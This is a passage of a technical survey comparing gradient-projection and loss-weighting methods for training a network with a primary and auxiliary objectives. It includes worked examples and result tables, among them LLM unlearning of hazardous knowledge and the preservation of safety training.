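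The gains on images were smaller. On the 20 tasks of CIFAR-100, a shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a stronger design that learns to route each task through different parts of the network raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On indoor scenes, where one network labeled objects, estimated distances and predicted the orientation of surfaces, PCGrad gave the best score on eight of nine measures.

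On those indoor scenes, the training loss fell about as fast without PCGrad as with it, but the loss on held-out images was lower with PCGrad for two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues concluded that on such problems PCGrad acts as regularization, which discourages memorization, and does not speed up optimization. Their hypothesis about conflict and curvature concerns optimization, so it does not explain this benefit.

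An average improvement may not be enough when one task is primary. In the street-scene results, PCGrad raised the labeling score from 53.0 to 53.6 and lowered the relative error in estimated distance, but the absolute error in distance rose by 19%. If a designer had added labeling only to improve absolute distance estimates, PCGrad would have made the primary result worse.

### MGDA, CAGrad and UPGrad

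Several other rules combine gradients with the same aim, and Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) analyze them together in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*. They call a step non-conflicting if its inner product with every gradient is zero or positive. They prove that if a rule's step is non-conflicting and is also a weighted average of the gradients, training approaches Pareto stationarity. The length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients measures how far training is from Pareto stationarity, where that length is zero. After T steps of a suitable size, the smallest length reached is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving that bound takes four times as many steps.

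The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the step that maximizes the smallest gain across objectives, with a penalty on the step's length. This step is the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example it is (0.1, 0.3), which gives each objective a gain of 0.1. The step is non-conflicting for any number of objectives, and training approaches Pareto stationarity at the rate just given. However, the shortest average is zero if any gradient is zero, so MGDA stops training the primary objective once an auxiliary loss reaches its minimum. A directly opposed gradient has much the same effect. Hu and colleagues simulated ten clients training an image classifier together while an attacker submitted a reversed and slightly noisy copy of one client's gradient. MGDA put nearly half of the weight on each of the two opposed gradients, so its steps became tiny. A version that capped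 the weight of each gradient reached much higher accuracy under attack, but its steps could conflict with some objectives.

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) searches within a distance of c times the average gradient's length from that gradient, where the designer chooses c, and picks the step with the largest gain for the worst-off objective. When c is below 1, training approaches a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary gradient descent would, but a step can still raise one of the losses. In the example, c = 0.5 gives a step of about (−0.15, 0.5), which raises the primary loss, and preventing that requires a c of at least 0.71. When c is 1 or more, every step is non-conflicting, but training is only guaranteed to approach a Pareto-stationary point.

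UPGrad (unconflicting projection of gradients) replaces each gradient with the nearest vector that conflicts with none of the original gradients, then averages the replacements. With two objectives, this gives the same direction as PCGrad. Unlike PCGrad, it guarantees a non-conflicting step for any number of objectives, along with the same rate of approach to Pareto stationarity. If the losses are convex, a weighted average of them also approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/T. UPGrad still updates the parameters when one gradient is zero and the others do not conflict, so a finished auxiliary objective would not stop training on the primary one.

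The rules produce steps of different lengths, so the table compares their gains in the example after rescaling every step to length 1.

| Rule | Direction before rescaling | Primary gain | Auxiliary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary gradient alone | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.15, 0.5) | −0.28 | 1.52 |
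| CAGrad, c = 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Neither these rules nor Pareto stationarity treats the primary objective differently from the auxiliary one. In the one-parameter example, every θ from 0 to 10 is Pareto stationary, including θ = 0, where the auxiliary loss is at its minimum and the primary loss is 100. Rules with the same guarantee can also reach different solutions. When Hu and colleagues trained a network to predict income with one accuracy loss and two fairness losses, four non-conflicting rules reached accuracies between 75.7% and 79.0%.

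### Three or more objectives

PCGrad guarantees a non-conflicting step for only two objectives, so the guarantee doesn't cover a designer who adds two auxiliary objectives to a primary one. With three or more objectives, a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed, and PCGrad makes only one pass. Hu and colleagues give an example with the gradients (1, √3, z), (−2, 0, z) and (1, −√3, z), where z is a small number such as 0.1. Seen from above, these point 120 degrees apart, and all three tilt slightly upward.

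PCGrad can create a conflict, as in the example with z = 0.1. The plain sum is (0, 0, 0.3), which has an inner product of 0.03 with each gradient, so it slightly improves all three objectives. If PCGrad goes through the tasks in the listed order, its altered gradients add up to about (0, −0.85, 0.67). The inner product of this step with the first gradient is −1.41, so the first loss rises. Randomizing the order does not prevent this, because each of the three gradients can be projected against the other two in either order, and six of the eight resulting combinations leave one objective worse off. Over many steps the harm is spread evenly across the objectives, but that does not help a designer who has one primary objective.

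Yu and colleagues extended their convergence theorem to more tasks only by assuming that the altered step stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients. The algorithm does not enforce this limit. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the projection passes until no gradients conflict.

### Unequal gradient lengths

Under PCGrad, two conflicting objectives each keep the same share of the gain they would make alone, so the one with the longer gradient still gains more. Menon and colleagues show that the gains are in the ratio of the gradients' squared lengths, 1 to 5 in the example. They propose Norm-PCGrad, which rescales the altered gradients to length 1 before adding them. This changes the ratio to that of the lengths themselves, 1 to 2.24.

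They tested it on physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by minimizing one loss for violating the equation and others for violating its boundary conditions. In one experiment, two networks each solved a wave equation in one part of a disk and had to agree where the parts met. Menon and colleagues measured the error relative to the true solution, so a network that always predicted zero would score 1:

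| Setup | Method | Error in first part | Error in second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grid of training points | No projection | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| | PCGrad | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | Norm-PCGrad | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Several staggered grids | No projection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | PCGrad | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| | Norm-PCGrad | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Projection helped in both setups, but correcting for length helped only with the single grid. PCGrad's result there also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64 in the first part, larger than the average error.

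### What the optimizer does to the step

The optimizer that applies PCGrad's result may change its direction again. Adam divides each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step this leaves little more than the signs, so Adam turns PCGrad's (0.2, 1.4) into roughly (1, 1). The inner product of (1, 1) with the auxiliary gradient (−2, 1) is −1, so the auxiliary loss rises despite the projection. Here the change favors the primary objective, but Adam doesn't guarantee this. Momentum can also bring conflict back, because it mixes in earlier gradients, which may not suit the current losses.

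*Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) measures how often this happens in physics-informed networks with two or three losses. The experiments used ConFIG, a method related to PCGrad whose steps never conflicted with any loss before they reached the optimizer. On three equations, the final update then conflicted with at least one loss in these shares of training steps:

| Optimizer | Updates in conflict with a loss |
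|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 51% to 86% |
| Adam | 13% to 65% |

The proposed fix projects the optimizer's update instead of the gradients and adjusts the optimizer's memory to match. This lowered the average error for every projection method and equation tested, by a median of 42% with two losses and 62% with three. With unaltered gradients, it also improved on plain Adam in all ten settings. To check whether the benefit came from taking shorter steps, the experiments compared projected updates with unprojected ones of the same length, starting from the same parameters. The projected update did better on the worst-affected loss 93% of the time.

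This is fairly strong evidence that removing conflict helps physics-informed networks. But an exact solution of the equation brings all of their losses to zero at once, so conflict there only hinders progress toward a shared minimum. A primary and an auxiliary objective may not share one. The results also complicate the explanation of PCGrad's early success. Yu and colleagues used Adam in their robot experiments, so many of the updates may have conflicted with some task despite the projection.

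### When there is nothing to project

If two gradients are nearly at right angles, PCGrad changes almost nothing. Rao and Rachuri (2026) observed this in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, a study of Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and generates images. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the other. One set of pairs contained answers and the other contained images.

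In the version with 7 billion parameters, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0001 over 200 pairs of examples, and 47.5% of the cosines were negative. The image gradients were about 14 times longer. Rao and Rachuri attribute this mainly to the length of the outputs, since an image takes 576 tokens and an answer only 30 to 100. They then compared several ways of training, using a score from 0 to 6 for the answers:

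| Training | Change in answer score |
|---|---|
| Answers only | +0.26 |
| Both tasks, equal weights | −0.01 |
| Both tasks, PCGrad | +0.02 |
| Both tasks, weights that balance gradient lengths | +0.01 to +0.04 |

PCGrad recovered almost none of the improvement that joint training had lost. Rao and Rachuri recommend balancing the gradient lengths instead, but their results don't show that this works better. PCGrad's change of +0.02 is within the range of changes from the three balancing methods, and none of these small changes was statistically significant.

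The experiment is also an odd test of competition between two objectives, because training on the image pairs alone also failed. Its loss stayed at about 0.69, the value for guessing which image in a pair is preferred, and image quality did not improve. The large image gradients therefore carried very little useful information and mostly added noise to the shared network, which projection cannot remove when the noise is at right angles to the other gradient.

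Noise may also have hidden some real conflict. Rao and Rachuri computed each gradient from a single pair of outputs, and even two gradients from the same task had an average cosine of only 0.040 for answers and 0.006 for images. If those cosines are low only because of noise, noise would also shrink the cosine between tasks by a factor of about 65. Correcting for this gives about −0.006 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the gradients would still be nearly perpendicular. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the measured average was −0.003, with 80% of the cosines negative. If the noise was similar there, the true value would be around −0.2, a moderate conflict. PCGrad could do little about it, because it projects the noisy gradients one batch at a time, and at a cosine of −0.003 each projection removes only 0.3% of a gradient's length.

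## How can training give the primary objective priority?

PCGrad slows progress on the primary objective to keep the auxiliary loss from rising, which makes little sense when the auxiliary loss has no value of its own. Several methods instead leave the primary gradient unchanged and alter only the auxiliary one. They differ mainly in how much of the auxiliary gradient they keep.

### Switching the auxiliary gradient off

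The simplest rule is gating, which Du and colleagues based on the cosine similarity between the primary and auxiliary gradients. At each step, training computes both gradients on the shared parameters, then updates those parameters with the sum if the cosine is zero or positive, or with the primary gradient alone if it is negative. Each head keeps learning from its own loss in either case. A weighted version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive, but Du and colleagues mostly used the on-off version because small batches give a better estimate of a cosine's sign than of its value.

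With the primary gradient (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient (−2, 1), gating takes the step (1, 0), and the primary gain stays at 1. Gating also does well in the one-parameter example, where the auxiliary loss helps until θ passes 0 and then holds θ back. With λ = 1, the combined steps bring θ to 0.12 at step 40, about 15 steps sooner than the primary loss alone would. The gate then closes, and θ continues toward 10. After 200 steps, the primary loss is 0.15 with gating, 0.28 with the primary loss alone, and 25 with the weighted sum.

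Du and colleagues proved that with small enough steps, gating converges to a point where the primary gradient is zero. Any auxiliary update the gate lets through has an inner product of at least zero with the primary gradient, so the combined update is still a descent direction for the primary loss. The proof holds even if the auxiliary update is not the gradient of any loss, as happens in reinforcement learning.

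The proof does not show how fast training will be, or that the auxiliary objective will help at all. Du and colleagues constructed a case where gating slows training down. In it, the auxiliary minimum lies inside a nearly flat region of the primary loss. Steps toward that region lower the primary loss a little, so the gate stays open. Once the parameters are there, progress is slow because the primary gradient is tiny.

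They tested gating on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The primary task was to recognize one class among all the others, and the auxiliary task was to recognize the second class. Some pairs were near, such as huskies and malamutes, and others were far, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. With near pairs, accuracy rose faster at first with gating than with training on the primary task alone, and all methods ended at similar accuracy. With far pairs, joint training was less accurate throughout, while gating eventually matched training on the primary task alone.

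But with far pairs, gating didn't start to block the auxiliary task until around step 15,000, which is surprising because their cosines were mostly negative under joint training. Du and colleagues suggest that the estimates were too noisy, and claim only that their method avoids the worst outcomes. They compared gating with a joint run at λ = 1, so a smaller fixed weight might have prevented some of the harm that gating prevented.

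Gating can leave much of the harm in place. In another experiment, the primary task was to read handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to read the same digits rotated. At 135 degrees, the error was 2.11% with training on the primary task alone, 2.50% with joint training and 2.37% with gating, so gating removed a third of the increase in error.

The clearest gains came in reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues trained an agent to find rewards in small grid worlds with advice from a teacher. The teacher had learned in the same worlds when they contained additional, larger rewards, so some of its advice led to places that no longer held rewards. After 10,000 steps, agents that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1 point, agents that added the teacher's gradient scored 1, and agents with gating scored 3. But when the teacher was perfect, gating did worse than adding the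 gradients, because noise in the cosine made the agent reject good advice. In their experiments on Atari games, Du and colleagues averaged the cosine over many steps before comparing it with a threshold.

### Removing only the opposing part

When gating blocks (−2, 1), it also discards the component (0, 1), which is at right angles to the primary gradient and so does not change the primary loss to first order. One-sided projection keeps that component by applying PCGrad's formula to the auxiliary gradient only. This turns (−2, 1) into (0, 1), so the step is (1, 1). The primary gain is 1, but the auxiliary gain is −1, so the auxiliary loss still rises. With λ = 3, the step would be (1, 3), which lowers both losses and still has a primary gain of 1. To first order, then, a larger λ no longer reduces the primary gain.

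Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this projection to train image classifiers on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones, some of which belonged to none of the classes. The auxiliary loss relied on labels that the network guessed. Images from outside the classes mostly produced gradients at right angles to the primary gradient. The gradients that opposed it came from difficult images that belonged to the classes but that the network had mislabeled. Projection removes that opposition but leaves the noise from the images outside the classes. It improved existing methods in most of the tested settings.

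An asymmetric rule can also protect the secondary objective. In *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, Varam and AlHajri (2026) rescale the gradients to similar lengths, then keep the update as close as possible to the primary gradient while guaranteeing the secondary objective a share τ of the progress it would make alone. In the example, τ = 0 gives the update (0.2, 0.4), which cuts the primary gain to 0.2, and any τ above about 0.22 makes the primary loss rise. The rule suits a secondary objective that is a requirement, but not one that is useful only for helping the primary objective. Varam and AlHajri used it to remove 90% of an image classifier's structure, which lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 70.9%.

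### Projecting against a running average

*Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) explains why noise can make one-sided projection almost useless. In a large network, the noise in a batch gradient can be much larger than the true gradient. Projection then removes the part of the auxiliary gradient that lies along an essentially random direction, which is on average a fraction 1/p of it in a network with p parameters. Nearly all of the auxiliary gradient remains, including its opposition to the true primary gradient, so the result is similar to training on a weighted sum of the two objectives with the auxiliary weight λ multiplied by 1 − 1/p.

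Their method, Bloop, projects against a running average of the primary gradients instead:

average ← (1 − ρ) × average + ρ × new batch gradient

In the Bloop paper, ρ is usually 0.01, so roughly the last hundred batches determine the average. If the noise in different batches is independent, the noise in the average is typically about 7% as long as the noise in a single batch. Bloop uses the average only for the projection, and the primary part of the step is still the fresh batch gradient.

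The average has to track the changing parameters, so ρ must be larger than the step size. Hsieh and colleagues proved that if both shrink at suitable rates as the run gets longer, the primary gradient approaches zero. They tried several values of ρ while training a small language model. At 0.001 the average was out of date, and both losses were worse. At 0.9 it was so noisy that the run resembled training on the weighted sum. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 worked, with different trade-offs between the losses.

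Unlike gating, Bloop always projects, even when the gradients agree. If the auxiliary gradient were (2, 1), Bloop would still use only (0, 1) and give up an extra primary gain of 2. In the one-parameter example, no direction is at right angles to the primary gradient, so Bloop amounts to training on the primary loss alone, without the head start that gating gets. Bloop is designed this way because Hsieh and colleagues mainly have in mind auxiliary losses that measure something worth having. In one experiment, the primary loss was next-token prediction on 30 million web documents, and the auxiliary loss was the same prediction on 20,000 news articles of higher quality. They wanted to lower the auxiliary loss with as little harm as possible to performance on the primary one.

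Bloop did well by that standard. Hsieh and colleagues compared the pairs of losses that each method reached over a range of values of λ. Bloop gave better combinations than the weighted sum on the language data and in English-to-German translation, and the advantage carried over to new text. It also did better when the auxiliary loss was the size of an image classifier's parameters, but it did not improve on the weighted sum when one network had to classify two image collections. PCGrad matched the weighted sum in every experiment, which Hsieh and colleagues attribute to noise. These comparisons show that Bloop can reduce an auxiliary loss with less harm to the primary loss, but they are weaker evidence that it makes an auxiliary loss more helpful to the primary objective.

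### Helpful, harmful and neutral parts

*Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition* (Dery, Dauphin and Grangier, 2021) compares the auxiliary gradient with more than one primary direction. The method computes the primary gradient separately for each example in a batch and finds the few directions along which these gradients are largest. The part of the auxiliary gradient outside those directions is neutral. Along each direction, the auxiliary component is helpful if it has the same sign as the average primary gradient and harmful otherwise. The designer then chooses a weight for each of the three parts.

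If (1, 0) is the only primary direction, the auxiliary gradient (−2, 1) splits into a harmful part, (−2, 0), and a neutral part, (0, 1). Dropping the harmful part gives one-sided projection. Dery and colleagues also tried reversing it, which here adds (2, 1) to the primary gradient and gives (3, 1). The primary gain rises to 3, but only because the step along the primary gradient is three times as long. A larger step size would have the same effect. With several primary directions, reversal also changes their relative weights.

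| Rule | Step | Primary gain | Auxiliary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gating | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| One-sided projection, λ = 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| One-sided projection, λ = 3 | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful part reversed | (3, 1) | 3 | −5 |

Dery and colleagues tested the decomposition on the 20 tasks of CIFAR-100, treating each in turn as primary and the other 95 classes as one auxiliary task. Average accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary joint training and 75.6% for PCGrad. Reversing the harmful part worked best for 11 of the 20 tasks.

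A second test had only 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs for the primary task, with eight other classes as the auxiliary task. Accuracy rose from 65.3% with joint training to 67.1%, a difference not much larger than the spread between runs. The best setting kept only the neutral part of the auxiliary gradient and discarded both the helpful and the harmful parts. Dery and colleagues think this made it harder for the network to memorize its 100 examples, which would mean that the "helpful" part had mainly helped it memorize them.

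The choice of directions also affected accuracy. In a smaller search on the same task, comparing signs separately for each parameter gave 51.4% accuracy, about chance, while the directions that Dery and colleagues recommend gave 62.2%.

### Unlearning without losing other knowledge

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies one-sided projection to unlearning, or training a language model to lose specific knowledge. It treats keeping the model's other abilities as the primary objective and forgetting as the auxiliary one, so the projection protects the gradient for keeping those abilities. The labels are a little odd, since forgetting is the reason for the training.

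Researchers in one study tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The forgetting loss used hazardous texts, and the primary loss was ordinary prediction of Wikipedia text. They projected the forgetting gradient separately in each module of the network. They also proposed SAGO, which compares the two gradients for each parameter. It uses only the primary gradient where their signs are opposite, and only the forgetting gradient elsewhere.

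The table gives accuracy on two tests. Accuracy should fall on the hazardous biology questions but not on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the hazardous texts, and NPO and SimNPO are gentler versions of it. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Forgetting loss | How the gradients are combined | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 64.4% | 59.8% |
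| Gradient ascent | Weighted sum | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| | One-sided projection | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| | SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% |
| NPO | Weighted sum | 30.5% | 38.2% |
| | One-sided projection | 32.9% | 55.4% |
| | SAGO | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO | Weighted sum | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| | One-sided projection | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| | SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% |

The size of the conflict probably explains these large effects. In a parallel experiment on computer security, the average cosine between the two gradients was −0.40 under the weighted sum. Most cosines reported for ordinary auxiliary tasks are close to zero, so projection removes far more here. SAGO beats projection by only 0.6 to 1.1 points of MMLU on this test. SAGO also compares signs parameter by parameter, which did worst for Dery and colleagues, so its success may not carry over to other problems.

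Xiao and colleagues tuned the methods to forget roughly the same amount, then compared what each model retained. That is a fair design, but they report varying the loss weights only when they needed to match the forgetting scores. Gradient ascent with the weighted sum had already reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance, and a lower weight on forgetting might have preserved more of the model's general knowledge.

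Developers can protect safety training in the same way. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes SafeGrad, which projects the gradients of a user's task so that fine-tuning does not undo a model's safety training. It also points out that such methods need the protected objective's gradient at every step, which often doubles or triples the computation required for training.

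### Where the protection ends

All of these rules protect the primary loss only to first order, so a step of finite length can still raise it. Suppose the primary loss is the bowl ½(x² + y²) and the parameters are at (1, 0), where its gradient is (1, 0). A descent step using the primary gradient with a step size of 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. With the same step size, using (1, 1) instead lowers the loss only to 0.25, and using (1, 3) raises it to 1.25. All three have the same first-order gain, but the auxiliary part also moves the parameters in the y direction, up the side of the bowl. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the step size below which the primary loss must fall. In this example, the limit is 1 for the primary gradient alone, 0.5 for (1, 1) and 0.1 for (1, 3).

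This also affects a theorem in which Dery and colleagues state that a step along the helpful and neutral parts cannot raise the primary loss if the step size is at most 1/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature. Their proof leaves out the curvature of the primary loss. In the bowl, L is 1, and a step of 0.5 along the neutral part (0, 1) raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.625.

The problem is worst near the end of training, when the primary gradient is short and noisy but the auxiliary gradient may still be long. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) therefore adds a cap, so that the projected auxiliary gradient is never longer than the primary one. Without the cap, the auxiliary gradient could push the parameters away from a minimum of the primary objective that they had almost reached.

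Optimizers can undo one-sided projection too. If the primary gradient is (1, 1), an auxiliary gradient of (−1, 1) is at right angles to it. But if Adam shrinks the second coordinate to a third, the auxiliary part becomes (−1, 1/3), which opposes the primary gradient. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, met this problem in a model of the water cycle. Their primary loss measured the fit to observations, and their auxiliary loss pushed ten copies of the model to disagree about how much water evaporates through plants. Their method, NANO, projects after the optimizer's rescaling, keeps the auxiliary gradient out of the optimizer's memory and caps the auxiliary step. The table shows the primary loss on test data, averaged over three runs:

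| Method | Median copy | Worst copy |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 1.919 | 2.130 |
| One-sided projection | 1.887 | 2.163 |
| Bloop | 2.135 | 2.429 |
| NANO | 1.876 | 2.034 |

Bloop raised the median loss by 11%, so its guarantee did not protect the primary objective here. But Gikalo and colleagues did not tune the strength of the auxiliary loss for each method or test which part of NANO accounted for its better result. Plain one-sided projection came close to NANO on the median copy.

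Even perfect protection of the primary training loss would not protect performance on new data. For example, gating would switch off weight decay whenever it opposed the training gradient, but that opposition is what discourages memorization. Du and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a step that raises the loss could also help a network leave a poor minimum. They saw neither effect in their experiments and suspect that both matter less in very large networks. The cats-and-dogs experiment is a partial counterexample, because the best rule there discarded the gradient components that lowered the training loss.

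Xiao and colleagues' second benchmark shows that the protection can be narrow. They trained a model to forget 50 famous people, used articles about 50 other people for the primary loss, and then asked about people closely connected to the forgotten ones. The original model scored 85.1 on those questions. After gradient ascent, the score was 15.5 with the weighted sum, 18.8 with one-sided projection and 32.1 with SAGO. Using SimNPO instead raised the score with projection to 53.5, still far below the original. The primary gradient came from articles about other people, so it carried little information about what the model knew about the people in the questions.

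Finally, removing conflict from one step does not prevent it in the next. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point about symmetric projection in *MCPDisCo*, and it applies equally to one-sided projection. In the computer security experiment, the average cosine between the original gradients was −0.52 with one-sided projection and −0.40 with the weighted sum, so the two objectives conflicted more strongly when training kept removing the conflict. A model may also have to forget several things in turn, and each new round of forgetting risks undoing an earlier one. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) addresses this risk by projecting against directions saved from the earlier rounds, and protects retained knowledge with an ordinary weighted loss.

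## Is a well-chosen weighted sum enough?

Gating and projection need a separate gradient for each objective at every step. An alternative is to keep the weighted sum, whose gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, and choose λ well. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the more elaborate methods achieve anything that good weights cannot.

### Why one λ may not suit a whole run

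The loss weight λ multiplies the auxiliary gradient, so its effect depends on the relative lengths of the auxiliary and primary gradients, which change during training. If the primary loss falls quickly and its gradient shrinks, a λ that had a modest effect at first can make the auxiliary gradient dominate the update later. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a related problem, in which tasks with small losses stop contributing early and perform worse than they would if trained alone. Instead of equal weights, it proposes giving denoising, the main task, five times the weight of the others, or dividing each loss by its value in an earlier run.

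The range of suitable weights also changes with the gradients, so a weight that works at one step may fail a thousand steps later. With a primary gradient of (1, 0) and an auxiliary gradient of (−2, 1), the weighted sum is (1 − 2λ, λ). A small step lowers the primary loss if λ is below 0.5 and the auxiliary loss if λ is above 0.4, so both fall when λ is between these values. Such a range exists for any two conflicting gradients that are not exactly opposed. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that methods that only rescale losses are powerless against gradients more than 90 degrees apart, but with two losses the right weight is enough to improve both, because rescaling changes the combined step even though it leaves the angle between the gradients unchanged.

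In the one-parameter example, the primary loss is lowest at θ = 10 and the auxiliary loss at θ = 0. After 200 steps, training with any positive constant λ gives a higher primary loss than training on the primary loss alone. Gating gives a lower primary loss than both, because it in effect uses a λ of 1 for the first 40 steps and 0 afterward. An auxiliary objective can therefore cause strong negative transfer, meaning harm at every positive constant weight, and still help if its weight changes at the right time.

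### Weights computed from losses and gradients

Alex Kendall, Yarin Gal and Roberto Cipolla proposed uncertainty weighting in 2018. The network learns a number σ for each task, which stands for the amount of noise in that task's answers. For two tasks that predict quantities, the total loss is

L_total = L_primary / (2σ_p²) + L_aux / (2σ_a²) + log σ_p + log σ_a

A larger σ gives a task less weight, and the logarithms keep σ from growing without limit. For fixed losses, the total is lowest when each σ² equals its task's loss. Each task then has a weight of 1 divided by twice its loss, which amounts to

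λ = L_primary / L_aux

This corrects for losses on different scales, but it also raises the weight of an auxiliary loss that is falling quickly, whether or not it helps the primary objective. In the one-parameter example, if σ adjusts immediately and the steps are very small, θ moves right from −20 until it reaches 0. There the auxiliary loss becomes zero and its weight grows without limit, so θ stays at 0 with a primary loss of 100. The effect is milder in practice because real losses rarely reach zero.

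GradNorm, which Zhao Chen and colleagues also published in 2018, balances the lengths of the gradients. Let G_i be the length of task i's gradient on a shared layer, multiplied by the task's weight w_i. GradNorm adjusts the weights to reduce

the sum over tasks of |G_i − G_mean × r_i^α|

Here G_mean is the average of the G_i. To get r_i, GradNorm divides the task's current loss by its initial loss, then divides that ratio by its average over all tasks. A task that has made less progress than average has an r_i above 1 and gets a longer gradient. The designer chooses α, which sets how strongly GradNorm favors such tasks. After each adjustment, GradNorm rescales the weights to sum to the number of tasks.

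With α = 0, GradNorm adjusts the weights to equalize gradient lengths. To first order, adding an auxiliary gradient of the same length multiplies the primary objective's gain by 1 + cos, where cos is the cosine between the two gradients, so a cosine of −0.89 leaves only 11% of the gain. In the one-parameter example, GradNorm with any α above 0 settles at θ = 4 if its weights adjust immediately. Both losses have then fallen to 4% of their starting values, so progress is balanced, but the primary loss is 36, compared with 25 under a constant λ of 1.

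Both methods suit a network whose tasks all matter. Neither measures whether the auxiliary objective improves the primary result.

### Weights chosen by primary performance

A designer can measure that directly on validation data, which are examples held out from training for making such choices. Jiang and colleagues do this during training with a method called ForkMerge. It relies on a simple property of a single training step. Write θ(0) for the parameters after a step on the primary loss alone and θ(1) for the parameters after a step on the sum of both losses. A step with any other λ then gives

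θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ(0) + λ θ(1)

A designer can therefore test many values of λ by mixing two sets of parameters, without any further training. But a single step changes performance too little for a reliable measurement, and choosing λ at every step could fit the accidents of the validation data. ForkMerge therefore trains for many steps between choices:

1. Copy the current network into two branches.
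2. Train one branch on the primary loss alone and the other on the primary and auxiliary losses together, for the same number of steps.
3. Mix the parameters of the two branches in different proportions, with λ between 0 and 1, and measure the primary performance of each mixture on the validation data.
4. Keep the best mixture, copy it into both branches, and repeat.

If joint training only did harm in a round, the best λ is 0 and ForkMerge discards the joint branch. In the one-parameter example with rounds of 20 steps, ForkMerge selects the joint branch in the first two rounds and the primary-only branch in all the others, which is the same schedule that gating followed.

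After many steps, mixing two networks is no longer the same as training one network with an intermediate λ. Jiang and colleagues tested whether mixing still has a similar effect by combining networks that had trained separately for 25,000 steps. As they increased the jointly trained network's share of the mix, accuracy on paintings and on line sketches followed the same patterns as when they had raised λ.

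They tested ForkMerge on their collection of images in six styles, treating each style in turn as the primary task. Among 30 pairs of a primary and an auxiliary style, training with equal weights caused negative transfer in 23, and ForkMerge avoided it in all 30. The table shows accuracy when all the other styles served as auxiliary tasks:

| Training | Average over six styles | Line sketches |
|---|---|---|
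| Primary task alone | 69.8% | 73.0% |
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 50.8% |
| Uncertainty weighting | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| GradNorm | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| PCGrad | 63.3% | 50.4% |
| Cosine rule of Du and colleagues | 62.3% | 56.6% |
| Joint training, then primary task alone | 70.4% | 73.0% |
| ForkMerge | 71.1% | 73.0% |

Most of ForkMerge's advantage here comes from its ability to turn the auxiliary tasks off. Training on all the styles and then continuing on the primary one came within 0.7 points of ForkMerge. Jiang and colleagues also took their validation images from half of the original test set, so they chose λ using images from the same source as the final test.

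On indoor scenes, ForkMerge improved on separate networks by an average of 4.0%, compared with 0.3% for equal weights and 2.1% for the best competing method. On a shopping site's records, it raised the average AUC for predicting clicks and purchases from 0.796 to 0.807, while equal weights lowered it to 0.793. (The table for this experiment lists identical scores for two of the competing methods, so at least one row is probably wrong.)

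A comparison with a tuned constant weight is more informative than these comparisons with equal weights. Jiang and colleagues made one on image classifiers that had only a few labeled examples. The auxiliary tasks needed no labels, and one of them was to recognize how far an image had been rotated. The table shows the error on test images:

| Training | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | House numbers (SVHN) |
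|---|---|---|
| Primary task alone | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Equal weights | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| Best constant weights from a grid search | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| ForkMerge | 13.1% | 5.5% |

In both cases, tuned constant weights achieved about three quarters of ForkMerge's improvement over equal weights. The rest may come from changing λ during training, but averaging the parameters of two networks can also improve accuracy by itself.

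ForkMerge takes about as much compute as two training runs, plus the validation, while a grid search needs a full run for every value it tries. With K auxiliary tasks, ForkMerge can use K + 1 branches and drop the least useful ones after the first merge.

### The case for the plain sum

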